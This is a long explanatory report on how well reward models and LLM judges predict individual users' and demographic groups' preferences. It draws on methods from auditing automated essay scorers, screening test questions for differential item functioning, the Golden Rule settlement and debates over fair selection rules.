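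The correction can therefore repair calibration, meaning how high a rating or how confident a prediction should be. This helps a developer who wants to forecast satisfaction or set a cut-off. It does not help a user who prefers the warmer of two answers when the reward model ranks the drier one first. A user who consistently preferred the responses the model ranked lower would have a negative true slope, but shrinkage pulls the estimate towards a positive average. Only one of the 1,394 participants had a negative slope after shrinkage. More participants could have reversed preferences on particular topics, because each person's line averages over everything they asked about.

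### Whom shrinkage hurts

Shrinkage works worst for people with unusual tastes and few ratings. Suppose two people both have true offsets 30 points below average. If one has left six ratings, the weight is 0.56, so that person's shrunk offset will on average be only 17 points below the mean, and predictions will be 13 points too high. If the other has left 100 ratings, the remaining error is about one point. The first person's predictions are still better than the common line's, which would be 30 points too high, but a developer could easily mistake that improvement for a complete fix. If people in a small group share an unusual taste and seldom leave ratings, the predictions for them will all be wrong in the same direction. *PEBS* recommends auditing minority raters separately when such cases matter.

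The correction also made predictions worse than the common line for 28% of participants. Many of them probably have ordinary tastes but gave a few ratings that looked unusual by chance. On average, the correction did worse than the common line with about three ratings per person and better with five or more.

### Past ratings and demographics

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographics help a language model predict individual people's ratings. They gave the model a scoring layer like a reward model's and trained it on data from five tasks, in which 2,614 people rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a unique rater ID, or both.

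When the model predicted new ratings by people in its training data, their demographics helped a little and their IDs helped much more. Adding demographics to the IDs didn't help. For people who weren't in the training data, neither made a noticeable difference.

The explanation seems to be that a full demographic profile can identify an individual rater. In the intimacy data, only one rater was a Pacific Islander man aged 45–49 with a high-school education or less, so the model could learn his rating habits from his profile. Sixteen raters were white women aged 18–24 with a college degree, so their profile doesn't identify any one of them. Demographics improved predictions mainly for raters with unique profiles, and didn't consistently help for those with common ones. All the raters were in the United States. Orlikowski and colleagues note that Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found the opposite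 in another dataset, where demographics improved predictions and rater IDs made them worse.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, which measures how much each kind of information about a person improves predictions. The person's past ratings helped most, followed by a short description of their values that a language model wrote from those ratings. Demographics generally added little, except on OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions, where political affiliation predicted answers well.

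People may still fall into groups that demographics don't capture. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters by their values, just two clusters preserved 60% of the usable information about raters in safety ratings and 51% in OpinionQA. The personalised reward model in *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also draws on users with similar preferences. *PEBS* reports that this model reduced the error on PRISM by 8.1% in the stricter test, compared with 5.9% for individual lines.

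These studies mostly concern ratings of single texts. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) studied choices between chatbot responses in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They gave Llama judges of three sizes different information about PRISM users. The table shows how often the judges predicted the user's choice.

| Judge | No information about the user | Demographics | Examples of past choices |
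|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 51.7% | 55.0% | 51.7% |
| 8 billion | 52.8% | 54.1% | 54.9% |
| 70 billion | 54.4% | 53.9% | 57.8% |

The margin of error is about 1.2 points. Past choices helped the largest judge most, but the smallest judge gained only from demographics, perhaps because it couldn't infer much from examples. Accuracy is low throughout because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed strongly.

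Even a person's own ratings may add little once a model has been tuned on everyone's. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues tuned one chatbot on all PRISM participants' pooled preferences and another that also learned an adjustment for each participant. In blind comparisons, the 530 returning participants preferred both to an untuned model, but preferred the personalised chatbot only marginally over the pooled one. Two years had passed since the original ratings, so some people's tastes may have changed.

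### Benchmarks for individual preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models and LLM judges on the needs of individual users instead of demographic groups. It starts with 2,830 questions, each from a different user, and a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one response that met the user's wishes and one that avoided them. Gemini-3-Flash, the best of the judges and reward models tested, chose the response that met the user's wishes in 72–76% of pairs, depending on the subject. When it was given the list, it did so in 98–99% of pairs.

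The gap of more than 20 points is easy to misread because, in the main test, the models knew nothing about the user beyond the question and so could not identify a purely personal wish. They could do better than chance because many of the wishes were things most people want. The rejected responses were also slightly worse in general. People rated their helpfulness 4.3–4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9–5.0 for the preferred responses. Adding the user's past questions to the input made standard reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when another model first turned those questions into a list of likely wishes.

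In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) instead put the preference in the prompt. They generated four answers in different styles to each question, then had a language model write a prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the better-suited answer in 70% of pairs and ranked the best-suited of the four answers first 49% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

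These errors can't come from a lack of information about the user, since the prompt made the preference clear. They suggest that better user profiles won't be enough if reward models often fail to use the preferences stated in prompts. But language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so the benchmark doesn't show how often a reward model's scores would conflict with real users' preferences.

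### A group gap can matter and still explain almost nothing

Low explained variance is weak evidence that a reward model predicts all groups equally well, because a sizeable gap for a small group adds little to it, as with the SAT's errors for Black students. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 58% of the choices of a group that makes up 5% of users, and 66% of everyone else's. The model makes eight more errors per hundred pairs for that group than for other users, but group membership explains only about 0.13% of the variance in whether the model gets a pair right.

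Race can be nearly useless for predicting how a particular person will rate a comment even when a judge's errors are larger, on average, for Black annotators. Both can be true of the same data. Three of the five tasks that Orlikowski and colleagues used also appear in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, where most LLM judges' ratings were closer to White annotators' than to Black annotators'.

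Demographic groups can also differ clearly in their aggregate preferences. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* ranked 28 language models using the preferences of 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked second among British people aged 18–34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so chance probably explains some of the smaller shifts.

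A group audit tests whether a system works about as well for some people as for others. This is a question of fairness, and it matters whether or not race or sex helps predict anyone's taste, because people are discriminated against on these grounds and laws such as the Civil Rights Act forbid it. Combining many people's choices within a group also makes much smaller shortfalls detectable. With 45 pairs, one person's agreement rate has a standard error of about seven points, which is too large to tell whether the reward model predicts that person's choices poorly.

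Group averages can also hide differences between people in the same group. Suppose a reward model agrees with everyone in one group 65% of the time, while in another group it agrees with half the members 80% of the time and the other half 50%. Both groups average 65%, so an audit of averages would find no gap, even though the model does no better than chance for half of the second group. An auditor can detect this by estimating how much agreement varies between people within each group, after subtracting the variation that sampling error would produce.

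## How do testing organisations check automated essay scorers for group differences?

Checking automated essay scorers for group differences is the closest precedent for a group audit of a reward model. Both kinds of model are trained on people's judgements of texts and then used in place of some of those people. Researchers have compared machine and human scores for different groups of test-takers since at least 1999.

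Automated essay scoring dates from the 1960s, when Page had a computer count 30 features of student essays, such as the number of commas and the average sentence length. A regression on these features explained about half the variance in human scores. E-rater, the best-known modern scorer, belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the TOEFL English test and the GRE graduate admissions test. Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment*, describe the standard version as also being a regression on human ratings. Its ten features include error rates in grammar and usage, measures of organisation and vocabulary, and similarity to essays that people scored high or low.

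### The usual thresholds

Most testing programmes take their thresholds from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), whose framework covers scorers for high-stakes tests.

| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Agreement between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Loss of agreement compared with two human raters | Less than 0.10 |
| Mean difference between machine and human scores, all test-takers | Less than 0.15 standard deviations |
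| The same difference within each group | Less than 0.10 standard deviations |

Agreement here means either a correlation or a quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A correlation of 0.70 means the machine scores account for about half the variance in human scores.

The bottom row of the table is the fairness check. For group $g$, the standardised mean difference is

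$$\mathrm{SMD}_g = \frac{\bar M_g - \bar H_g}{s_g},$$

where $\bar M_g$ and $\bar H_g$ are the group's average machine and human scores and $s_g$ is a standard deviation. If a group averages 3.4 from people and 3.52 from the machine, and the standard deviation is 0.8, the result is 0.15, which is over the limit.

Williamson and colleagues also proposed comparing groups on the correlation between machine and human scores, the reliability of test scores, and how well machine scores predict an outside outcome. They gave no numerical limits for these comparisons. Johnson and McCaffrey report that the mean difference is the most commonly used check. A recent competition to score items from the main US national school assessment required only the mean difference.

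When a scorer exceeds the limit, the testing organisation investigates, and may then revise the scoring model, drop the question or leave it to human raters. On an earlier version of the GRE, ETS reduced the risk in advance by using e-rater only to check the human score. A large discrepancy between the two scores triggered another human rating, so e-rater's errors rarely affected a test-taker's score.

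### Error relative to the true score

All four checks compare the machine with human ratings, which contain errors of their own. Testing researchers therefore define an essay's true score $T$ as the average of the ratings that all qualified raters would give it. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, examine a measure based on this idea:

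$$\mathrm{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad E[(M-T)^2] = E[(M-H)^2] - \sigma^2_{\text{rater}}.$$

Suppose human ratings have a variance of 1, of which 0.25 is rater error, and the machine's mean squared error against those ratings is 0.40. Subtracting the rater error leaves a mean squared error of 0.15 against the true scores, which have a variance of 0.75. The PRMSE is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.75 = 0.80. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for a scorer that gives every essay the average score.

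This matters for groups because raters may be less consistent on one group's essays, and inconsistent raters lower machine–human agreement, just as inconsistent users lower a reward model's agreement rate. The drawback is that the rater error is unknown unless two people have scored some of the essays, and a group comparison needs such essays from every group.

### E-rater and test-takers' countries

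Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared human and machine scores by gender, ethnicity and country. According to Johnson and McCaffrey, the standardised differences showed that the machine gave Chinese test-takers relatively higher scores than people did, and gave Arabic and Hindi speakers relatively lower ones.

Essay length is one possible explanation. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, note that better writers tend to write more, so length almost always correlates with human scores and a machine can learn to reward it. Another is "shell text", stock phrases that students memorise and can use for any topic. A human rater may notice that a long, well-formed introduction contains no ideas, while a machine that counts errors and words may still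 reward it. Students taught to write this way would then score higher with the machine than with human raters.

### Why a fair scorer can fail

The standardised mean difference can flag a scorer that treats every group alike. An imperfect scorer pulls its predictions towards the overall average, which lowers the scores of good essays and raises those of bad ones. This lowers the average score of a group with many good essays, even if the scorer has no information about groups.

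Johnson and McCaffrey derive the size of this effect. If the machine score is the best linear prediction of the true score, and the groups' true scores average $\mu_g$ above or below the overall mean, then

$$E[M-H \mid g] = -(1-\rho^2)\,\mu_g,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between machine and true scores. With $\rho^2 = 0.75$, a group whose true scores average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean gets machine scores 0.15 too low. That exceeds the limit of 0.10, although two equally good essays from different groups have the same expected machine score.

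*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) shows this with spoken answers from an English test. The researchers sampled equal numbers of speakers of six languages and built several artificial scorers, including one that only added random noise to the human score. This scorer still exceeded the limit for German speakers (−0.13), who had the highest human scores, and Japanese speakers (+0.11), who had the lowest.

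Comparing people with the same human score solves this problem, and the result is called the conditional score difference. The table shows how much of the variation in scoring errors was explained by native language, with and without matching people on human score.

| Scorer | All answers | At the same human score |
|---|---|---|
| Human score plus noise | 5.8% | Not significant |
| Random numbers | 18.9% | Not significant |
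| Speaker's home country and test country only | 0.2% | 20.7% |
| A working speech scorer | 1.7% | 6.2% |

The scorer that used only countries, and nothing people said, looks almost perfectly fair in the middle column because it gave each group roughly its average human score. The conditional difference shows that it is not fair.

For the working scorer, German speakers' machine scores were 0.11 points too low overall compared with Spanish speakers', but 0.16 points too high when the comparison was between essays with the same human score.

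### Correcting for rater error

Comparing test takers who got the same rating from one human rater runs into the problem that makes an unreliable admissions test overpredict the lower-scoring group's grades. German speakers usually score higher than Japanese speakers, so among test takers rated 2, the German speakers have higher true scores on average, and an accurate machine gives them higher scores.

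In the speech data, two raters' scores correlated at only 0.66. A rough calculation from the groups' averages suggests that rater error alone would put German speakers about 0.1 points above Spanish speakers at the same human rating, and Japanese speakers about 0.2 points below. The observed differences were 0.16 and −0.33, so more than half of each may come from rater error.

Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, check for group differences in machine scores by conditioning on the true score. Nobody observes the true score, so their method combines the human and machine scores into a statistic that summarises the available information about it. The analyst then tests whether group membership is still related to the machine score after controlling for that statistic.

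In their 2023 chapter, Johnson and McCaffrey offer two alternatives. One is a structural equation model, which treats the true score as a hidden variable and tests whether the line linking it to the machine score, and the scatter around that line, are the same in every group. The other, errors-in-variables regression, is easier to follow. For two groups it amounts to

$$\delta = (\bar M_1 - \bar M_0) - \frac{b}{\rho_w}\,(\bar H_1 - \bar H_0).$$

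Here $b$ is the slope of machine scores on human scores within groups, and $\rho_w$ is the share of within-group variance in human scores that isn't rater error. Rater error flattens the slope, and dividing by $\rho_w$ corrects for this. The remaining difference, $\delta$, is how much higher the machine scores group 1 than the other group when their true scores are equal.

They tried both methods on three questions from a reading test for middle-school students, with more than 16,000 answers to each. The scorer was deliberately simple and used only the pairs of letters that appeared in an answer. On two questions the group effects were tiny, though statistically significant in the structural equation model. On the third, scored on a four-point scale, the scorer gave Asian students 0.22 points more than American Indian and Alaska Native students with the same true score.

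The letter pairs helped explain this gap. Four of the five pairs that most favoured Asian students came from words in the question, such as "persuasive", which these students repeated more often. Their answers also contained more distinct letter pairs (127 on average, compared with 82), and most pairs raised the score slightly. The larger number of pairs alone accounted for about 0.07 points.

The acceptable difference depends on the stakes, how much the question counts and whether a human rating also contributes to the score, so Johnson and McCaffrey set no universal limit to replace 0.10.

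### Language models as essay scorers

In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, an early ETS test of a general-purpose chatbot model, Johnson and Zhang (2024) studied GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. FutureEd reports that they gave it 13,121 argumentative essays written by American students between 2015 and 2019. GPT-4o often gave lower scores than human raters did, including a 3 for 1,221 essays that the raters had given a 5.

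The results raised concern about bias against Asian American students, but The Hechinger Report cautioned that one study couldn't prove it and asked whether these students' high achievement played a part. That is plausible, because a scorer that marks down the best essays from every group will lower the average most for the group with the largest share of them. The average gap alone therefore can't show whether the scorer is biased against Asian American students.

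In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) had Gemma-3-27B, an open model fine-tuned on 480 essays, score 12,100 TOEFL essays on topics it hadn't seen in training. Speakers of 11 languages wrote 1,100 essays per language. The public data give the human scores only as low, medium or high, so Gayed compared essays within each band.

German speakers' essays scored 0.55 standard deviations above the average for their band, and French speakers' 0.32 above. Korean and Japanese speakers' essays scored 0.34 below, and Chinese speakers' 0.23 below. The model rated as medium 51% of the essays by speakers of European languages that people had rated low, but only 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages. The number of training essays from each language didn't explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish had almost equal numbers, but their speakers' scores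 were off in opposite directions.

Gayed suggests that the model may be sensitive to features of writing that reflect the writer's first language, or that the bands may be too wide. A medium-band essay by a European writer may be better than one by an East Asian writer, because more European writers score near the top of that band.

If human scores are normally distributed within each region, the published shares in each band imply regional differences of roughly 0.02 points among low essays, 0.1 among medium ones and at most 0.2 among high ones. The model's scores differed by 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30. Rater error could plausibly add about 0.1 to the expected differences, so coarse bands and rater error together might explain half the gap in the lower two bands and most of it in the top one. The rest looks like a real difference in how the model scores these groups.

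Other scorers have also favoured German speakers. Gayed cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was more lenient than human raters towards all four language groups tested, and most lenient towards German speakers. But Chinese test-takers, who had an advantage with e-rater, were at a disadvantage with Gemma. An audit of one scorer therefore can't replace an audit of another, even when both were trained on TOEFL essays.

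A language model may also recognise a writer's background without being told. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), scoring errors were larger for non-native writers than for native ones when the model had correctly guessed the writer's language background, but not when it had guessed wrong. This doesn't show that recognition caused the errors, since essays with unusual grammar are probably both easier to identify as non-native and harder to score.

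Many public essay datasets contain little or no demographic information, which limits checks for group differences. In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, Debelak and Ziegler (2026) define fairness as similar accuracy and an average error near zero in every subgroup. Their example compares essay topics instead of groups of students, and they found violations even between topics. Small groups are another obstacle, and *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a test designed to work better with small samples.

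### A conditional difference for a reward model

The same calculation works for a reward model fitted directly to numerical ratings, because the model's scores are on the same scale as the users' ratings. In this invented example, 100 gardeners and 100 anglers each rate one response to their own question.

| User's rating | Gardeners | Model's average score | Anglers | Model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
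| 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 60 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 3.0 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 60 | 3.5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| All | 100 (average 3.5) | 3.25 | 100 (average 2.5) | 2.55 |

At every rating, the model scores anglers' responses 0.2 points lower than gardeners'. This conditional difference is in the opposite direction to the average difference, which seems to favour anglers. On average, the model scores gardeners' responses 0.25 points below their own ratings and anglers' responses 0.05 points above theirs.

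An auditor still has to allow for noise in the ratings. The model's score rises by 0.5 for each extra rating point within both groups. If 80% of the within-group variance in ratings reflects stable opinion, the corrected slope is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and

$$\delta = (2.55 - 3.25) - 0.625 \times (2.5 - 3.5) = -0.075.$$

Most of the apparent penalty for anglers has gone. If the share were 71%, the penalty would be zero. The auditor can't tell which of these is true without repeated ratings from the same users.

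The conditional difference shows whether responses that two groups like equally well get equal rewards, which matters when a model is trained on those rewards. Cleary's regression instead compares the groups' ratings of responses that got the same reward.

When the reward leads to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to block a response, an analyst can test for differential algorithmic functioning. This method adapts DIF tests to algorithms by matching people on a variable that ought to determine the decision. For a chatbot filter, the analyst could match on the user's rating and check whether the filter blocks responses to anglers more often than equally rated responses to gardeners.

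### Where the comparison with essays fails

ETS trains its essay raters to use a scoring rubric, certifies them before they start and monitors their work. Supervisors slip essays with agreed scores in among the others to catch raters who are too harsh or too lenient. The average rating across qualified raters is therefore a sensible target for an automated scorer, and a rater who strays far from it is probably making a mistake.

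Users have no rubric, and someone who dislikes a popular response isn't making a mistake. If the true score were an average over all users, it would measure popularity. An audit of fidelity therefore has to use the settled opinion of the person or group in question as the true score.

Another difference is that the groups in essay scoring are groups of writers. Testing organisations can assign raters to essays at random, so a rater's errors should not depend on the writer's group. Johnson and McCaffrey's corrections rely on this to use one estimate of rater error for all writers. In preference data, the raters belong to the groups, so an auditor needs a separate estimate of rater error for each group and some evidence that the groups use the rating scale in the same way.

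Audits of essay scorers are most relevant when an LLM judge replaces trained annotators who apply written criteria, for example to check whether answers are factually correct. The same methods can then be used almost unchanged, but their main weakness remains that they assume the human ratings are fair. If the annotators undervalue answers in a certain dialect and the judge learns to do the same, the audit won't detect the bias.

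## Which remedies worked in testing?

Testing organisations faced complaints that tests predicted some groups' outcomes wrongly, and that some groups scored lower and so lost jobs or college places. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. Reward models are meant to predict preferences, so remedies for wrong predictions matter more here. The best-supported of these remedies is to add information that the test leaves out. The best-known attempts to deal with score gaps directly were the Golden Rule settlement and within-group norms. The testing company that signed the settlement later called it a mistake, and Congress banned within-group norms in hiring.

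### Adding predictors and lengthening the test

In a chapter of *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement*, edited by Dorans and Cook, Liu and Dorans recommend looking for other or additional predictors when a common regression line mispredicts a group, though they warn that good ones are hard to find.

College admissions data show how much adding a predictor can help. Aguinis and colleagues used College Board data to recompute the variance that group membership adds to a prediction. That variance grows with the square of the gap between the groups' prediction lines, so the square roots of their figures show roughly how each gap changes when a college adds a predictor.

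| Change | Women and men | Black and white | Hispanic and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add high-school grades to the SAT | 30% smaller | Little change | Little change |
| Add the SAT to high-school grades | 20% larger | 45% smaller | 50% smaller |

Adding a predictor helps if it measures something that the others miss and that differs between groups. It can also add its own gap, as the SAT does for women. Colleges had a reason to combine the two predictors regardless of the effect on groups, because together they predict grades better than either does alone.

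Lengthening a test makes it more reliable, which shrinks the intercept difference that comes from random error. If the new questions are as good as the old ones, a test that is $k$ times as long has reliability

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.8 and group means one point apart, the intercepts differed by 0.2. Doubling the test's length raises the reliability to 0.89 and cuts the difference to 0.11. Quadrupling the length cuts it to 0.06. Lengthening a test helps little when it is already reliable. Random error probably explained only about a fifth of the overprediction for Black students in the SAT data, so even a perfectly reliable SAT would leave most of it.

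### Repairing the outcome measure

Sometimes a test seems to mispredict a group's performance because the performance ratings are biased. Suppose a test predicts that one group's job performance will average 0.3 standard deviations below another's, but supervisors rate it 0.4 below. The test then seems to overpredict the group's performance by 0.1. Fair ratings would eliminate that gap if supervisors underrate the group by 0.1, but widen it if they overrate the group. The regression can't distinguish these cases, so an employer needs separate evidence about the ratings, such as objective records of work.

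Testing organisations have more control when they employ the raters. Zieky, in another chapter of Dorans and Cook's book, advises them to hide test-takers' personal characteristics from scorers where possible. Where this isn't possible, as with recorded speech, scorers should train on speakers with different accents, so that they learn to ignore accent when the test isn't meant to measure it. Two people should score each response independently, with a third to settle large disagreements. An organisation should retrain a scorer who keeps favouring some groups, and disqualify the scorer if that fails.

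### Screening questions for DIF

Most large testing programmes check each question for differential item functioning (DIF), by comparing people from different groups who have the same total score. ETS converts the resulting odds ratio $\alpha$ into

$$D = -2.35\,\ln\alpha$$

and sorts questions by the size of $D$. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, examines how strict these rules are and how many test-takers they need.

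| Category | Size of $D$ | What ETS does with the question |
|---|---|---|
| A | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 | Uses it first |
| B | Between A and C | Uses it if the test plan requires |
| C | At least 1.5, and significantly above 1 | Uses it only if the test plan requires and an independent panel finds it fair |

A $D$ of 1.5 means one group's odds of answering correctly are about 1.9 times the other's. In the earlier invented example, where anglers' odds of choosing a supportive response were 2.5 times gardeners', $D$ is a little over 2. That is large enough for category C, but with only 200 people it isn't significantly above 1, so the pair falls in category B.

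The panel is needed because a flagged question may be fair. Zieky's example is English words with Latin roots, which Hispanic test-takers may find easier than others with the same total score do. Such words still belong in a vocabulary test. By contrast, some groups had more trouble with answer options printed side by side than with options in a column. Layout has nothing to do with what the test measures, so a test developer can change it.

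Removing flagged questions usually has little effect on a group's average. Suppose two groups' averages differ by nine correct answers on a 60-question test, and three questions are each 12 percentage points harder for the lower-scoring group than for people in the other group with the same total score. Replacing those three questions with neutral ones narrows the gap by only about 0.36 of a question. In practice the change may be even smaller, because some flagged questions favour the lower-scoring group. When people with the same total score are compared, a group that does worse on some questions must do better on others to reach that total.

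Screening doesn't seem to remove differential prediction either. ETS had long been screening SAT questions for DIF when the students in the largest SAT study took the test, yet their scores still overpredicted some groups' college grades and underpredicted others' in the familiar pattern. Testing organisations kept DIF screening because it catches faulty questions at a modest cost.

### The Golden Rule settlement

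In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed the Illinois exam for insurance agents sued ETS and the state's insurance department, alleging racial bias. The parties settled in November 1984. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) reported that ETS admitted no guilt and paid no damages, and that the agreement would last seven years.

The settlement required ETS to prefer questions that at least 40% of Black test-takers, 40% of white test-takers and 40% of all test-takers answered correctly, if the rates for Black and white test-takers differed by no more than 15 points. Within each content area, ETS had to use the questions with the smallest differences first, and it could use other questions only when the preferred ones ran out. *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* (Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt, 1989) explains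 that the limits included an allowance for sampling error. For a question answered by 1,000 people, 100 of them Black, the 15-point limit became about 20 points.

The rule compares whole groups, whereas DIF screening compares members of each group who have equal knowledge. The rule can therefore miss a question that works differently for different groups. For example, the pair with the 2.5 odds ratio would pass, because similar shares of gardeners (54%) and anglers (58%) chose the supportive response.

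The rule can also reject a good question in favor of one that measures knowledge less well, because the better question shows a larger gap when groups differ in knowledge. If two groups differ by one standard deviation, a question of medium difficulty will show a gap of about 12 points if it correlates at 0.3 with knowledge, and about 24 points if it correlates at 0.6.

Several studies found that reducing score gaps between groups made tests less reliable. Hackett, Holland and colleagues (1987), in *Test Construction Manipulating Score Differences Between Black and White Examinees*, built sections of a graduate admissions test to make the racial gap as small as possible while keeping the content and average difficulty the same. Tesh (1990), in *Conceptualizations of test bias and adverse impact*, reports that reliability fell from 0.77 to 0.71 for one type of question and from 0.69 to 0.58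 for another. Only 64 Black test-takers took these versions.

The rule may not narrow the gap. Linn and Drasgow found that only 25 of 85 SAT verbal questions met both limits. Many of the rest were hard questions on which Black and white students did about equally well, so removing them could widen the average gap. Some variants of the rule did widen the gap in a separate study by Marco.

Tesh tested the rule on 1,807 students in Georgia, using their eighth-grade scores to predict their tenth-grade scores. Keeping only the preferred questions narrowed the racial gap but made the eighth-grade tests less reliable and less predictive. It didn't consistently bring the regression slopes closer together. When Tesh applied the rule to both years' maths tests, the difference between Black and white students' slopes fell from 0.053 to 0.023 with the version of the rule that ignored sampling error,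 but rose to 0.060 with the version that allowed for it.

Shapiro and colleagues, who had worked for Golden Rule, a plaintiff, reported better results from the insurance exam itself. Among people with similar education, Black test-takers' pass rates rose significantly from 1985 to 1987, while white test-takers' rates hardly changed. But the two years' applicants may have differed in other ways, and the results from individual test forms are less clear. On six older versions of the general life insurance section, the average gap in correct answers between Black and white test-takers was between 8.5 and 13.3 points. On three new versions, it was 10.0, 9.9 and 6.8 points. Shapiro and colleagues' charts show only the version with the 6.8-point gap. They blame ETS for giving the rule low priority and using a small pool of questions.

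In January 1987 the president of ETS, Gregory Anrig, called the settlement a mistake. According to Tesh, Anrig later wrote that the procedures were cumbersome, had not improved the tests, and had apparently not reduced the performance gap. By then a settlement in Alabama had set a limit of five points for teacher certification tests, and legislators in several states had proposed similar rules. The main American associations for educational research and measurement opposed the bills, and none had become law by 1990. In 2000 a federal court declined to make Texas use such a procedure for its high-school graduation test.

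*Educational Measurement* (2026), the latest edition of the measurement profession's standard handbook, describes a fair test as one that gives as much relevant information as possible, regardless of test-takers' irrelevant characteristics. The profession still doesn't define fairness as equal scores.

### Adjusting only the questions that differ

A partial-invariance model keeps every question but lets the intercepts or loadings of the faulty ones differ between groups. Suppose gardeners and anglers have the same opinion of a response and answer four questions about it, but anglers rate "helpful" eight points lower. A simple average makes the anglers' opinion look two points lower. The model gives "helpful" its own intercept for anglers and uses the other three questions to compare the groups, so the two-point difference disappears.

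The method depends on knowing which questions work the same way in every group. If anglers gave lower ratings than other groups on two of the four questions, they might like the response just as much but rate those two questions unusually low, or they might like it less and rate the other two unusually high. The data would fit both explanations equally well. Questions that work the same way in every group are harder to find when there are more groups.

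In *Adjusting Group Intercept and Slope Bias in Predictive Equations*, Austin and French (2020) used eight questions about confidence in maths to predict the maths scores of 485,490 students in 68 countries and regions. The questions' loadings were similar everywhere, but their intercepts differed in 32 places. Austin and French adjusted the common regression line's intercept and slope for each country, rather than letting individual questions' parameters vary. This reduced the average error in predicted scores, compared with a line fitted to each country separately, from 7.8% to 3.2%. Predictions improved in all but 11 places, where the error was already small.

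This shows that group-level corrections can help, but not that they are better than fitting a separate line for each country, which would have no error by this measure. The corrections also used each country's maths scores, and Austin and French checked them on the same students.

### The 1970s dispute over fair selection

Even if a test predicts equally well for everyone, people can disagree about whom an employer should hire. In the 1970s, psychologists proposed several rules for fair selection. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 applicants each. The majority group averages one standard deviation higher on the test, and scores correlate at 0.3 with job performance in both groups. Both groups have the same regression line, so the test is fair by Cleary's definition.

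The employer hires the 200 majority applicants with the highest scores. Doing well means performing above the majority's average, so 500 majority applicants and 382 minority applicants would do well if hired. The number of minority applicants to hire differs greatly from rule to rule.

| Rule | Minority applicants hired | Share of them who do well |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary: hire by predicted performance, using a common line | 33 | 65% |
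| Linn: those hired do well equally often in each group | 22 | 67% |
| Thorndike: the number hired is the same fraction of those who would do well | 153 | 57% |
| Cole: people who would do well have the same chance of being hired | 184 | 56% |

Under the common cut-off, people who would do well have a 27% chance of being hired if they are in the majority and 6% if they are in the minority. This is mainly because the test predicts performance weakly, so many good workers get scores typical of their group, and the typical minority score is further below the cut-off.

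Petersen and Novick showed in 1976 that the rules of Thorndike, Cole and Linn contradict one another unless the test predicts perfectly. Each rule also conflicts with the same rule applied to rejection. For example, Thorndike's rule compares the number hired with the number who would do well, but one could as reasonably compare the number rejected with the number who would do badly. The employer in the example would then hire 11 minority applicants instead of 153. Liu and Dorans add that Thorndike's and Cole's rules are hard to apply because they require knowing how rejected applicants would have performed.

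Petersen and Novick concluded that the concept of group parity was "neither useful nor tenable". They preferred decision theory, in which the employer states how good or bad each outcome is and chooses the cut-offs with the best expected result. Darlington had similarly proposed in 1971 that employers should say openly how much expected performance they would give up to hire a minority applicant. Employers can then use statistics to work out the consequences of that choice, but not to make it.

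### Separate equations and within-group norms

If an equation fitted to everyone mispredicts a group, the most direct correction is to fit a separate equation for that group. With enough data, this removes the group's average error. But as Liu and Dorans point out, people may consider it unfair to treat applicants differently because of their group. Separate equations also often disadvantage the groups that reformers wanted to help. In college admissions, they would raise the predictions for women but lower them for Black and Hispanic students.

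Within-group norms usually move scores the other way. In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, converted scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) into percentiles within each applicant's racial or ethnic group. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), an article critical of the practice, gives the example of four applicants for a bookkeeping job who all had a raw score of 300. The Black applicant's score became 83, the Latino applicant's 67, and the white and Asian applicants' 45. Neither applicants nor employers saw the raw scores.

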